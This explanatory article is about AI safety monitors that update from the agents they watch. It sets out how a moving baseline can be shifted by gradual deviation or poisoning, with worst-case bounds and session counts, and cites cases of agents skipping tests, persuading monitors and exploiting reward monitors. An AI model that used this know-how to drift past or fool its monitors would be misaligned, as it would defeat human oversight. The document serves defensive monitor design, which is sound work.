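# Risks when an AI monitor learns from the system it monitors

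## How a monitor works and how it learns from what it watches

An AI monitor scores the behaviour of another AI system, called the monitored model, and flags what looks harmful or wrong. Companies use monitors to catch chatbot users who want help with a cyberattack, and to catch unauthorised actions by software agents, which write code, run commands and move files with little supervision. People can do this checking too, but they do it poorly on routine approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each met one plainly dangerous command among the approval prompts of a coding session. The testers stopped 13.6 percent of those commands. Anthropic's own automated monitor, which the company was about to switch on by default, stopped 89 percent.

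A monitor that works at release may not work a year later. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector of jailbreaks (prompts that trick a language model out of its safety training) on one month of data, then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent because users kept finding new ones. A monitor that its operator leaves unchanged after release, like this detector, is called a frozen monitor. An adaptive monitor is one that the operator updates during deployment with data from that deployment. Updating keeps the monitor current, but the risks of adaptive monitoring arise because the monitored behaviour then influences the standard used to judge it.

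### What goes in and what comes out

A company might run a coding agent that handles 10,000 sessions a week, with a monitor that gives each session a score between 0 and 1. The simplest input for the monitor is text: the user's requests, the agent's replies and any reasoning the agent writes down. A text monitor is usually a second language model with a prompt that describes what to look for. Engineers call a monitor a guardrail if it screens a language model's inputs or outputs and can block them. They call a language model a judge if it scores another model's output, for an evaluation or as a training reward. Running a second model on every session is expensive. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate that a monitor as capable as the model it watches can as much as double the cost of the service.

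A monitor can also look at actions. The monitor from the experiment above, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, meaning the commands, web requests and file operations the agent tries to execute. Anthropic removes the agent's prose because the agent could persuade the monitor to allow a deletion by explaining why it is safe. When the engineers put the prose and the tool results back in, the monitor did worse on their test set.

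The third kind of input is the monitored model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes while it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that turns activations into a score. It needs little extra computing because the monitored model has already done most of the work. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe with about 350,000 parameters on the activations of Beam, a far larger model from their employer, Reflection AI. The probe gives a harm score at every token (a word or piece of a word), so it can raise an alert mid-sentence. The team compared it with a text monitor built on the language model Kimi K3, setting each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 5 percent of a set of deliberately difficult harmless cases. At those thresholds, the probe caught 93.1 percent of the harmful passages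 and the text monitor caught 72.7 percent.

Whatever goes in, a number comes out, and the operator picks a threshold. With s(x) for the score of session x and τ for the threshold, the rule is

flag(x) = 1 if s(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise.

Kramár and colleagues use this rule for probes on Google's Gemini models and also tested a version with two thresholds. Cases below the lower threshold pass, cases above the upper one count as harmful, and a large language model reviews only those in between. When about 8 percent of cases went to the language model, the probe and language model together made fewer errors than either did alone, though the error bars were wide.

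Some scores measure how much a session resembles known harm, and these require labelled examples of harm. Others measure how far a session departs from a baseline, the monitor's record of what counts as normal. These require only ordinary sessions.

### Counting the errors

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. Recall is the share of harmful cases that it flags; the rest are misses. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the number of false alarms. Anthropic's coding monitor illustrates this trade-off. In tests, its first stage, a quick yes-or-no filter, wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of ordinary tool calls and missed 6.6 percent of the real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. A second stage then reasons through whatever the first one flagged. With both stages running, the false-positive rate fell to 0.4 percent and the miss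 rate rose to 17 percent. The 17 percent figure is based on only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

If each of the coding agent's sessions counts as one case, and 10 of its 10,000 weekly sessions are harmful, then at those rates the quick filter alone would catch nine of the ten but also flag about 850 harmless sessions. The full monitor would catch about eight, with 40 false alarms. Most operators would choose the full monitor, even though only about one in six of its flags would point to a harmful session.

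That ratio depends heavily on how rare harm is, and published tests tend to obscure this. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) lists earlier tests of such detectors, including three test sets in which between 39 and 46 percent of the cases were attacks. If 4,000 of the 10,000 sessions were attacks, the same monitor with the same error rates would be right in more than 99 percent of its flags. Attacks are far rarer in real traffic. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding sessions over five months, and that about 1,000 of them triggered a moderate-severity alert. Many of those were deliberate tests by OpenAI staff.

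The operator of the coding agent sees the 48 flags and can check them. The two harmful sessions that the monitor missed are among some 9,950 unflagged ones, which nobody checks. *Into the Unknown* (Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, 2021) states that the operator of a running system can compute precision (the share of flags that are correct), but only from the cases that the monitor reported and a person then labelled. Recall (the share of harmful sessions that are flagged) stays unknown unless somebody also samples the unflagged sessions.

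### Three routes from the watched system into the monitor

A monitor that measures departures from normal behavior needs an up-to-date baseline. Suppose a company refits the baseline every Monday by setting the flagging threshold so that 1 percent of the previous week's sessions score above it. A new version of the agent makes more web requests, all of them harmless, and flags jump from 100 a week to 2,000. The next refit raises the threshold, and flags fall back to about 100 a week.

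Vendors recommend this. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, advises weekly rolling baselines for agents under active development and monthly or longer ones for stable agents, and warns that a baseline frozen at deployment "will eventually flag every day as anomalous". There is good evidence that the worry is real. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built monitors that learn only from healthy runs. Each one takes the highest score that every healthy run reaches and sets the threshold at a quantile of those peaks:

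θ = the (1 − β) quantile of the peak scores of healthy runs,

where β is the share of healthy runs that the operator is willing to flag by mistake. Dubey calibrated a monitor on an agent running one language model and moved it to an agent running another, with the same task and tools. It then did no better than chance. Its AUROC, the probability that a failing run scores higher than a healthy one, was 0.527, where 0.5 is a coin toss, and it flagged 75 percent of healthy runs. After recalibration on the new agent's own healthy runs the figure was 0.885.

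Agents can also change without anybody replacing the model. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that write memories, skills and workflow rules for their own later use, so earlier sessions alter their later behaviour. Gradual change of this kind is called drift, and so is the gradual change in a baseline that is adjusted to follow the agent's behaviour.

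**Training on its own verdicts.** Here the monitor's flags determine which labels it learns from. In the purest form, no person takes part after the initial training. Piet and colleagues had their detector label each week's new prompts, then retrained it on those labels as if they were correct. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, this detector caught 99.7 percent of jailbreaks over ten months of data, against 95.8 percent for the version trained once. Retraining on true human labels also gave 99.7 percent, so the human labels brought no further improvement. The team notes that jailbreaks in their 2023 data changed slowly and that no attacker was adapting to the detector, and the result holds under those conditions. They expect self-labelling to fail against a wholly new technique, and they built a separate detector for that case.

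More often, a person supplies the labels, but only for what the monitor flagged. The monitor of Lukina and colleagues, which watches an image classifier, sends a human any input that lies too far from the familiar ones and adds the human's answer to the training data. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a tool that watches for drift in agent sessions, compares each prompt with a list of reference texts and lets users mark an alert as right or wrong. Each "wrong" multiplies the weight of the reference text behind the alert by 0.7 and each "right" multiplies it by 1.1, so it takes four confirmed alerts to offset one false alarm. Security products for agents combine this method with the first one. A Microsoft service establishes a baseline of each agent's normal activity and flags departures from it. If an administrator then chooses "Confirm safe", the service is meant to stop flagging similar activity.

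An operator can use feedback without retraining the monitor. *LiSA* (2026) leaves the underlying guardrail fixed and periodically updates a memory of rules drawn from user-reported corrections. These corrections still depend on what users notice.

**Building the monitor from the monitored model.** A monitor can get its training data, weights or inputs from the system it watches. Probes are the clearest example. Alfano and colleagues ran every recorded conversation through Beam, including those produced by other models, and trained their probe on Beam's activations. The probe therefore learns harm as Beam represents it. Anthropic's coding monitor is less closely tied to the agents it checks, since it ran on Sonnet 4.6, a model from the same family. Unlike the other two routes, this one doesn't require updates to the monitor. A probe depends on the monitored model from the start, even if it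 is never retrained.

### The case for updating: SESG

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) describes SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails) in detail. Since April 2026, SESG has been the main way that the Chinese company Sangfor Technologies updates a guardrail it sells. The guardrail is a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters that labels conversations as harmful or harmless. Before SESG, Sangfor's staff found each new attack, labelled fresh data by hand and retrained the model. This took 40 to 90 hours per threat, and they managed three or four threats a month.

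A round of SESG begins when Sangfor's security staff confirm a failure and write a description of it with at least 30 examples. Some failures involve a familiar harm in an unfamiliar form, such as a request for explosives rewritten in classical Chinese. Others look like ordinary text but involve a harm that the guardrail never learned, such as coaching for gamblers. Sangfor learns of many failures from customers and internal attack exercises. To find unnamed harms, SESG also measures how far each live conversation lies from its ten nearest training examples and keeps the conversations whose distance exceeds the 99th percentile of distances within the training set. A human reviews any cluster of at least 30 such conversations. SESG recomputes the percentile after each round so that a topic it has learned no longer counts as novel, which is a small case of a refitted baseline.

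Large language models then generate about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new disguise, they derive rewriting rules from the examples and apply these rules to old requests that are already labelled. For a new topic, they write harmful texts and similar but harmless ones, such as advice against gambling. A validation step checks format, labels and coverage, and sends faulty examples back.

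SESG then uses the deployed guardrail to rebalance the guardrail's own training data. The guardrail classifies every example eight times. An example counts as hard if the guardrail gets it wrong at least once or if its average confidence is 0.8 or lower. SESG keeps all the hard examples and a sample of the easy ones. The sample is at most half the number of hard examples for the label that the guardrail handles better, and at most a quarter for the other label.

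The split is uneven because a guardrail facing a new threat tends to err in one direction. On gambling, Sangfor's original guardrail caught only 43 percent of the harmful cases. On role-play jailbreaks, it caught 97 percent but also flagged 67 percent of the harmless cases. The hard examples for each threat therefore mostly share one label, and training on them alone overcorrects. When Ming and colleagues tried that, the F1 score (a combined measure of recall and precision, out of 100) was eight to nine points lower on both threats.

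Retraining follows. A new version goes into service if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. Below 90, SESG generates new data. Anything in between gets an extra stage of reinforcement learning, which two of the six rounds in the paper needed. With vₙ for the current guardrail and Eₙ for the evidence of its failure, one round is

vₙ₊₁ = Train(vₙ, Filter(vₙ, Validate(Gen(Eₙ)))).

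In the paper's formula, the current guardrail, vₙ, is the starting point of training and is also used to choose which examples to keep. In the paper's description of training, however, each round starts again from the base model and trains on all the examples retained so far, so that engineers can discard a bad round without leaving a trace of it. In that case, vₙ shapes its successor only through the choice of data. This influence still lasts, because every later version trains on what earlier versions selected. SESG therefore learns partly from its own verdicts, since the guardrail does much of the selection but the labels come from outside it.

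A typical round took 16 hours, or 24 with the extra stage, and about 2 hours of that was human work. From April to June 2026, Sangfor met 15 new threat scenarios, and SESG closed 14 of them. The last version scored above 96 on all six scenarios that the paper follows in detail, including false claims about territory, where the original had scored 22. Scores on six general safety benchmarks held steady or rose slightly.

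Two of the authors work for Sangfor, and the lead author did the research as an intern there. The company also drew the main test sets from its own traffic and chose the six scenarios from threats its own product had missed, so low starting scores are to be expected. The team released its test sets, and the last version scored between 92 and 97 on attacks reproduced from three published methods that were not part of its training. That result makes it hard to attribute the gains to memorised traffic, though an independent test would be stronger evidence.

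People still decide what counts as a failure and where to draw the line between harmful and harmless. They also take over when SESG fails twice, as it did with an attack in a language for which its generators produce poor data. Ming and colleagues keep the human confirmation because it makes the loop hard to poison. Other systems add different safeguards. For example, *Persona Guardrail* (2026) hides the guardrail's decision from the judge that relabels its traffic.

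An update can also make a monitor miss attacks that it used to catch. In the summer of 2026 the safety company Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's coding monitor, Anthropic strengthened it, and Apollo tried again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but it missed about 2 percent of those that the old one had caught. Overall, the share of attacks missed fell from 12 to 7 percent, a trade-off that most operators would accept. Freezing the monitor is not safe either, because it goes out of date and, if it supplies the reward in training, the model being trained learns to exploit it.

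### Three failures to look for

The first danger is that the monitor starts to classify deviance as normal. For example, the coding agent might begin to skip a required security test, in 20 sessions one week and 60 the next. A monitor that refits its baseline to recent sessions cannot distinguish this change from the harmless rise in web requests, so skipped tests gradually become part of the baseline. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the human counterpart the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to treat departures from its own rules as acceptable.

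Overfitting is a separate problem, in which the monitor fits one deployment's users, habits and the cases that happened to be flagged so closely that it loses accuracy on anything else. Such a monitor performs very well on last month's sessions but makes more mistakes when the company gives the agent to a new department or an attacker tries a method that isn't in the labeled data.

Finally, the monitor may share the monitored model's blind spots, which are the kinds of harmful or wrong behaviour it regularly fails to recognise. Researchers measure this overlap as error correlation, which is how much more often two systems err on the same cases than they would if their errors were independent. If the coding agent does not recognise that a command will expose a password, it may well issue the command, and a monitor that runs on the same underlying model may well score it as harmless.

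## How a moving baseline comes to accept deviant behaviour

A simple adaptive monitor turns each session into a list of numbers, such as counts of web requests, deleted files and failed commands, and uses the average of past sessions as its baseline. It scores a session x by its distance from the average c, ‖x − c‖, and flags the session if that distance exceeds a fixed threshold r. Normal sessions therefore lie within a ball of radius r around the average. Security engineers have used this method, called centroid anomaly detection, on computer networks since the 1990s. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) applies a version of it to language models, using a fixed average of replies known to be safe.

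In the adaptive version, the average moves after every session that the monitor accepts. If the monitor remembers n sessions, the new session x replaces an old one, xᵢ, and the update is

c′ = c + (x − xᵢ)/n.

The monitor can drop its oldest session or a random one. It can also subtract the current average instead, which removes the need to store sessions and gives c′ = c + (x − c)/n, an exponential moving average. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) proposes this formula for the alert thresholds of a monitor for AI agents. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) describes such baselines as common in production, and warns that a memory measured in hours may suit one agent and not another, because agents act at very different rates.

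### How far the average can move

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculate the worst case, in which every new session is deviant and the monitor accepts them all. The monitor treats sessions as normal if they fall inside a ball centred on the average, and D is the distance the average has shifted, measured in radii of that ball. At a shift of two radii, the new ball touches the old one at a single point, so almost nothing that used to count as normal still does.

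The monitor learns only from sessions it accepts, and an accepted session lies at most r from the current average. Under the moving-average rule, one session can therefore move the average by at most r/n. After i deviant sessions,

D ≤ i/n.

Dropping a random old session gives the same result on average, and Kloft and Laskov conclude that dropping the oldest is no safer.

A monitor that keeps every session is harder to move because each new session has less weight than the one before. The first deviant session moves the average by at most 1/(n + 1) radii, the next by 1/(n + 2), and so on. The sum of these steps grows only logarithmically:

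D ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

For a monitor that starts with 1,000 sessions, the two formulas give these minimum numbers of deviant sessions:

| Shift of the average | Memory fixed at 1,000 sessions | All sessions kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 radii | 100 | about 105 |
| 1 radius | 1,000 | about 1,700 |
| 2 radii | 2,000 | about 6,400 |
| 3 radii | 3,000 | about 19,100 |

A long memory helps a lot against large shifts but hardly at all against small ones. Its length also has to suit the volume of traffic. The coding agent with 10,000 sessions a week would fill a memory of 1,000 sessions in less than a day, and the worst case would be ten radii a week. The weekly baseline that AWS recommends for agents under active development would hold 10,000 sessions and reduce the worst case to one radius a week.

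Usually only some of the new sessions are deviant. If their share is ν, the harmless sessions pull the average back towards its starting point, and they pull harder the further it has moved. Kloft and Laskov's formula for the expected shift after one more session can be written as

E(Dᵢ₊₁) = E(Dᵢ) + [ν − (1 − ν)E(Dᵢ)]/n.

The term ν is the push from deviant sessions, and (1 − ν)E(Dᵢ) is the pull from harmless ones. The two balance when the expected shift equals ν/(1 − ν), and it never exceeds that value. If 5 percent of sessions are deviant, the cap is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053 radii. With a memory of 1,000, the average covers half that distance in about 730 sessions and then slows down. Two thirds of all sessions would have to be deviant to move the average by two radii.

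### What the cap depends on

The cap holds only if the monitor accepts every harmless session, even after its average has moved. Kloft and Laskov call this assumption "rather artificial". In practice, a monitor whose ball has shifted starts to flag some harmless sessions. It doesn't learn from flagged sessions, so they no longer pull the average back. Once enough harmless sessions fall outside the ball, the average can move quickly.

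Kloft and Laskov then drop the assumption, but they add a safeguard. The operator tracks the false-positive rate and, if it rises above a limit α, restores a safe earlier baseline and stops the updates. The cap becomes

E(D) ≤ [ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)].

With 5 percent deviant sessions and a limit of 0.5 percent on false positives, the figure is 0.058 radii instead of 0.053. The more realistic assumption therefore raises it only slightly, provided somebody measures the false-positive rate reliably and acts on it.

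Both versions also assume that harmless sessions always come from one fixed distribution, centred on the original average. Legitimate behaviour never changes in this model, so there would be no reason to update the monitor. The cap shows how well harmless data can hold a baseline in place, but not what happens when the harmless data also move.

A shift of only 0.05 radii may be enough for the detector to accept an attack. When Kloft and Laskov applied the detector to recorded web requests and 20 kinds of attack, the attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the ball. By their formula, the detector would accept these attacks once deviant data made up between 5.5 and 15 percent of the traffic. They simulated one attack for which the formula gave 15.2 percent, and the detector rejected it at 14 percent and accepted it at 16. For data like these, the top row of the table matters most, and in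 that row a full memory offers almost no extra protection.

An outsider would find it hard to supply 5 percent of the traffic on a busy website, but an AI agent produces all of the behaviour that its monitor learns from. If the coding agent skips a required test in 60 of its 10,000 weekly sessions, ν is 0.006 and the average can shift by about 0.006 radii at most. But a new model version, or a bad habit that the agent saves in its own memory, can change every session slightly. Then ν is 1, no harmless sessions remain to pull the average back, and the formula sets no limit on how far it can shift.

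### Slow drift against legitimate change

If behaviour moves steadily by v per session, a moving average settles about n × v behind it, and the monitor raises no alarm as long as that gap is smaller than r. With a memory of n = 1,000 sessions, the monitor therefore flags a steady change only if the behaviour moves by more than r per 1,000 sessions, no matter how far it moves in total.

A longer memory lowers the speed limit for harmful and harmless changes alike. With a memory of 10,000, both have to be ten times slower to pass. If a harmless change exceeds the limit and behaviour leaves the ball, the monitor flags every session, learns from none of them and cannot catch up without help.

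In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) tested both sides of this trade-off on five language-model agents. The agents exchanged answers to 50 questions, ten of which had answers that changed over time. The monitor reduced the group's behaviour to one number per step and raised an alarm when that number left a band around its average over a reference period. With a fixed reference period, the number drifted out of the band as the agents learned new answers, which caused repeated false alarms. Most of these false alarms disappeared when the monitor used the last 200 steps as the reference period.

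Helm and colleagues then made one agent replace up to 75 percent of its answers with a stock phrase. When the change took 10 steps, the adaptive band triggered an alarm. When it took 800, the band moved with the behaviour and the number stayed mostly inside it, while the other agents' accuracy slowly fell and then levelled off. The researchers prove that every adaptive band of this kind misses some sufficiently slow change, up to a ceiling that depends on the system. They conjecture that any monitor must either flag some legitimate learning or miss some slow deviation. The experiment is small, and they calculated its map of behaviour from the whole run, which a live monitor could not do. However, the arithmetic of the moving average supports the same conclusion.

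A frozen reference can catch slow drift. Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, simulated an agent that gradually changed its choice of tools. Low-risk tools fell from 72 to 26 percent of its actions, and moderately risky ones rose from 20 to 70 percent. The agent was allowed to take each of these actions, so a rule checker that checked each one separately raised no alarm. A score that compared recent behaviour with the agent's first 50 steps rose from 0.15 to 0.22. Fernandez argues that a rolling reference adapts to the drift and loses the signal. However, all the drift in this simulation counts as deviation, so the frozen reference was not penalised for false alarms as it was in the experiment by Helm and colleagues.

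How quickly a frozen monitor becomes outdated depends partly on its design. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* tested detectors that learn from an agent's tool calls. When fewer than about half of the calls used tools seen in training, the ranking of the detectors reversed. Randomly hiding some tool names during training largely removed the reversal, without updating the detectors during deployment.

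The same study included a monitor that has no baseline of past behaviour and instead asks a language model whether the agent's latest action pursues a goal that the user did not set. On a benchmark where detectors trained on other data did no better than chance, this monitor reached an AUROC of 0.930. If only 2 percent of sessions were attacks, most of its alarms would still be false. Even so, the result suggests that Helm and colleagues' conjecture is a better fit for monitors that compare an agent with its own past than for monitors that compare it with its instructions.

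### The detector at the water plant

The worst case is not always easy to reach. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) studied a detector for a small water-treatment plant that a university in Singapore runs for research. The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses sensor readings and then tries to reconstruct them. It raises an alert when the reconstruction error passes a threshold. The researchers repeatedly retrained it on new plant data, using only data that had raised no alert. They then tested whether false readings from a compromised sensor could gradually teach it to accept an attack.

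The test used ten attacks from the plant's public dataset, most of which report a false water level so that a tank overflows or runs dry. The detector withstood all ten at full size. Four weaker versions went undetected at first, one of them without any retraining. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of these, and halving the threshold stopped the fourth.

Kravchik and Shabtai offer two explanations. One is that the readings obey physical laws, so a false water level conflicts with the flow of water into the tank, and a detector that learns to accept the false level starts to flag ordinary readings. The other is that the network has few parameters, so it can't easily change its response to one pattern without disturbing its responses to others. Their choice of attacks may also have helped. They left out five attacks on sensors that the detector modelled poorly because the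 sensors' normal readings had shifted between the training and test recordings, although such shifts are the main reason to retrain a detector.

The result did not hold up well later that year, when Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, simulated seven attacks on data from the same plant. Retraining led the detector to accept all seven when it modelled readings two at a time, and still led it to accept six when it modelled longer sequences with a lower threshold for some attacks. Part of the difference may be because they simulated the attacks on normal recordings instead of replaying recorded attacks. Large shifts often required more added data than the original training set contained, and changes in the plant or an alert operator might interfere over such a long period. On artificial signals, however, they found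 that the detector would accept almost anything given unlimited time, as the formula i/n predicts for the simple average.

Some countermeasures made the detector harder to move. One was a lower threshold, which on this plant could fall to a quarter of its default value without causing false alarms. Longer sequences also helped, but reduced the detection score by 2 to 4 percent. A pair of detectors, one modelling short sequences and one modelling long ones, needed far more added data before both accepted the same deviation. In one test on artificial signals, moving the pair took 62 samples, compared with 8 and 5 for the detectors on their own.

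Monitors of AI agents have only a partial equivalent of the plant's physical laws, which is that some records of an agent's work have to agree with each other. If a coding agent reports that a test passed, the build server should have a record of the run, and if it deletes a file, the file should be missing from the next listing. A monitor that reads several such records can expose a false report, much as the extra sensors exposed a false water level. But nothing forces the agent to run the test, and if it skips the test and says nothing about it, the records contain no contradiction. The same is true if it opens more files than the task requires. Consistency checks therefore protect a baseline from false reports of what the agent did, but do little to protect it from gradual changes in the agent's behaviour.

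The second explanation applies to agents no better than the first. Describing an agent's behaviour takes many more numbers than the few sensor readings that describe a water tank. Kloft and Laskov simulated a monitor that drops whichever old session most resembles the new one, and found that the average could move faster as the number of dimensions grew.

### Adaptation without labels

A monitor built on a neural network can also go wrong when nobody is trying to shift its baseline. The clearest evidence comes from research on continual test-time adaptation, in which image classifiers keep adjusting to new conditions, such as fog or blur, without correct labels. These classifiers train on their own predictions, often by becoming more confident in them, so errors feed back into training. Over a long run, the classifier can collapse, assigning almost every image to a few classes.

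*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) compares several remedies on a long stream of images whose distortions change smoothly from one kind to another. The table shows the percentage of images that one classifier, adapted with a method called ETA, labelled correctly at three levels of difficulty.

| Policy | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
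| No adaptation | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| Adaptation without resets | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| Full reset at fixed intervals | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
| Partial reset when collapse threatens | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 |

Adaptation without resets did better than a frozen classifier on the easy stream but worse on the hard one. With a different type of network, it did worse than the frozen classifier at all three levels. Resetting the classifier to its original weights at regular intervals, a method Press and colleagues published in 2023, beat uninterrupted adaptation at every level, even though each reset erases everything the classifier has learned by adapting.

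That loss lowers accuracy after each full reset, and accuracy takes time to recover. When Lim and colleagues added fixed resets to a more stable adaptation method, accuracy fell slightly on the easy and medium streams and rose only on the hard one. Their method resets only when predictions become concentrated on too few classes. It restores only the layers nearest the output, where the damage starts, and uses further adjustments to recover useful knowledge. They also found that some unnecessary resets did no harm, and that accuracy improved when they made the trigger more sensitive.

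The trigger compares the current concentration of predictions with a moving average of past concentration, so it too relies on a moving baseline. Restarting that average after each reset limits how far it can follow a slow collapse. Lim and colleagues report that the trigger copes with uneven streams of images, but a monitor's stream is much more uneven. If 999 of every 1,000 sessions are harmless, a monitor that has collapsed into calling everything harmless produces almost the same mix of verdicts as one that works. An operator would have to look for the collapse another way, such as by running known harmful cases through the monitor.

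### Limiting what the baseline can learn

A common precaution is to keep suspicious data out of the baseline. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) specifies a monitor for user logins that recomputes its baseline every day and quarantines the events it has flagged. Events that an expert confirms as harmless return to the baseline, and malicious ones stay out permanently. Quarantine prevents a sudden attack from becoming part of the baseline while it is still under way. It doesn't prevent slow drift, which occurs in the worst-case formulas even though they assume that the monitor learns only from sessions it has accepted. The expert's review still helps, because the harmless events it returns to the baseline help hold the average in place.

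Deviation that persists without being flagged needs a different remedy. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) calls this problem baseline normalisation and warns that the statistical baselines in the security tools Wazuh and OpenSearch may lose sensitivity to it. One remedy is to pause baseline updates for a while. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) compared three kinds of reference for industrial detectors: a fixed one, a rolling one that refits every hour to a 12-hour window, and a guarded one that can pause refitting for up to 24 hourly updates. For a detector called FuSAG-Net, the AUROC was 0.848 with the fixed reference, 0.709 with the rolling one and 0.920 with the guarded one. A second detector, GDN, recovered only part of its loss with the guarded reference and did better with the fixed one. A third, GeCo, also lost much of its accuracy when its reference moved. An operator therefore has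 to test these policies on their own detector before choosing one.

Resetting the moving average to a checked baseline every m sessions limits its drift between resets to m/n radii. With a memory of n = 10,000 and a reset every m = 500 sessions, that is 0.05 radii, slightly less than the distance to the nearest attack in Kloft and Laskov's web traffic. Resetting to an unchecked recent baseline would not remove the drift, because that baseline would already include it.

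An operator can also limit the share of new data directly. Suppose a fixed set of checked sessions always has 95 percent of the weight in the average, and recent accepted sessions have 5 percent. Each recent session lies within one radius of the average when the monitor accepts it. The average can then move by at most 0.05/0.95 radii, the same 0.053 as before, but this time the limit holds even if the monitored model changes all its sessions at once and every recent session is deviant.

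Both limits also apply to legitimate change. A monitor whose baseline can never move more than 0.053 radii will flag a harmless new version of the agent for as long as that version runs. For the baseline to follow the new version, someone has to examine a sample of the new sessions and add the acceptable ones to the checked set.

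## How a monitor's own verdicts distort its training data

When reviewers see only the sessions a monitor flags, the company learns nothing about the rest. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem because the correct label exists only for cases that an earlier decision selected.

Suppose that 50 of the coding agent's 10,000 sessions in one week are deviant. The monitor flags 130 sessions, of which 30 are deviant and 100 are false alarms, and reviewers label all 130 correctly. The other 20 deviant sessions go unflagged. If the company retrains the monitor on the whole week and counts unflagged sessions as harmless, only 0.2 percent of all labels are wrong, but 40 percent of the deviant sessions are labelled harmless. These are the kinds of case the monitor already misses. If it catches deleted logs and misses skipped tests, for example, the training set contains 30 deleted logs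 labelled deviant and 20 skipped tests labelled harmless, so retraining makes the monitor more likely to pass skipped tests.

The company could instead train only on the 130 reviewed sessions. That avoids the wrong labels, but 23 percent of those sessions are deviant, compared with 0.5 percent of real traffic, and the set includes no ordinary sessions that the monitor left unflagged.

Wrong labels also make test results misleading. Measured against them, the monitor's recall is 30 out of 30, although its true recall is 60 percent. Suppose an engineer builds a better monitor that catches all 50 deviant sessions with the same 100 false alarms. A third of its flags are correct, but the 20 extra catches are counted as false alarms under the old labels, so its measured precision is 20 percent, below the old monitor's 23 percent, and the company might well reject it.

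### Card fraud and the investigators' phone calls

Banks have the same problem with card fraud. A classifier scores every authorised payment, and investigators phone the owners of the most suspicious cards. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, studied more than 75 million online payments, about 0.2 percent of them fraudulent, and assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day. If nobody disputes a payment within a set number of days, the bank adds it to the training set as genuine, even if it was a fraud that both the classifier and the cardholder missed.

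The bank therefore has two sets of labels. The investigators' answers arrive quickly but cover only suspicious payments, while the delayed labels cover everything but arrive a week or more later. Pooling them lets the delayed labels swamp the investigators' answers. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues instead trained one classifier on each set and averaged their probabilities:

P(fraud) = ½ P(fraud, from investigators' labels) + ½ P(fraud, from delayed labels).

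On both datasets, the average found more fraud among the 100 cards checked each day than a single classifier trained on the pooled labels. It also coped better with sudden change. When the researchers joined months of data that were far apart, the share of checked cards that were fraudulent fell by 7.7 percent with the average and by 12.5 percent with a classifier that used only delayed labels. The classifier trained only on investigators' labels was good at picking the most suspicious cards but by far the worst at ranking payments in general, as one would expect from its training data.

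Importance weighting, a standard correction for selective data, made the bank's fraud alerts less accurate. It weights each labelled case by the inverse of its chance of selection, so that cases the investigators were unlikely to check count for more. The bank selects payments because they look fraudulent, so the method gave the least weight to the payments most likely to be fraudulent. The same method worked when the researchers selected payments at random from those above 500 euros.

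Training two classifiers makes better use of the labels, but it doesn't find fraud that nobody noticed. The bank depends on cardholders to read their statements and dispute payments they didn't make. An agent's deviant sessions often have nobody to notice and report them in this way, because an action such as skipping a security test doesn't take money from anyone's account.

### Patrols that follow past arrests

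Selective labels do more damage when past findings also decide where people look next. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this with an urn that holds balls of two colours, one for each area of a city. Each day, a ball drawn at random decides where the only officer goes, and then returns to the urn. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes in. With n_A and n_B for the numbers of balls and λ_A and λ_B for the crime rates, the next ball added belongs to area A with probability

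n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B).

If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols is random, with odds that depend on the balls in the urn at the start, and the model never learns that the areas are alike. If the rates are 10 and 11 percent, all patrols eventually go to the second area, although its share in proportion to crime would be about 52 percent.

The team also ran the model on data from Oakland, California, for the two areas with the most recorded drug incidents. Estimates of actual drug use implied that the first area should get 56.7 percent of patrols, but the model eventually sent all of them there. Including crimes reported by residents can reduce this distortion, because those reports don't depend on where police patrol. With equal weight on reports and police findings, the team's equation gives the first area about 60 percent of patrols, assuming that residents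 of both areas report crime at its true rate.

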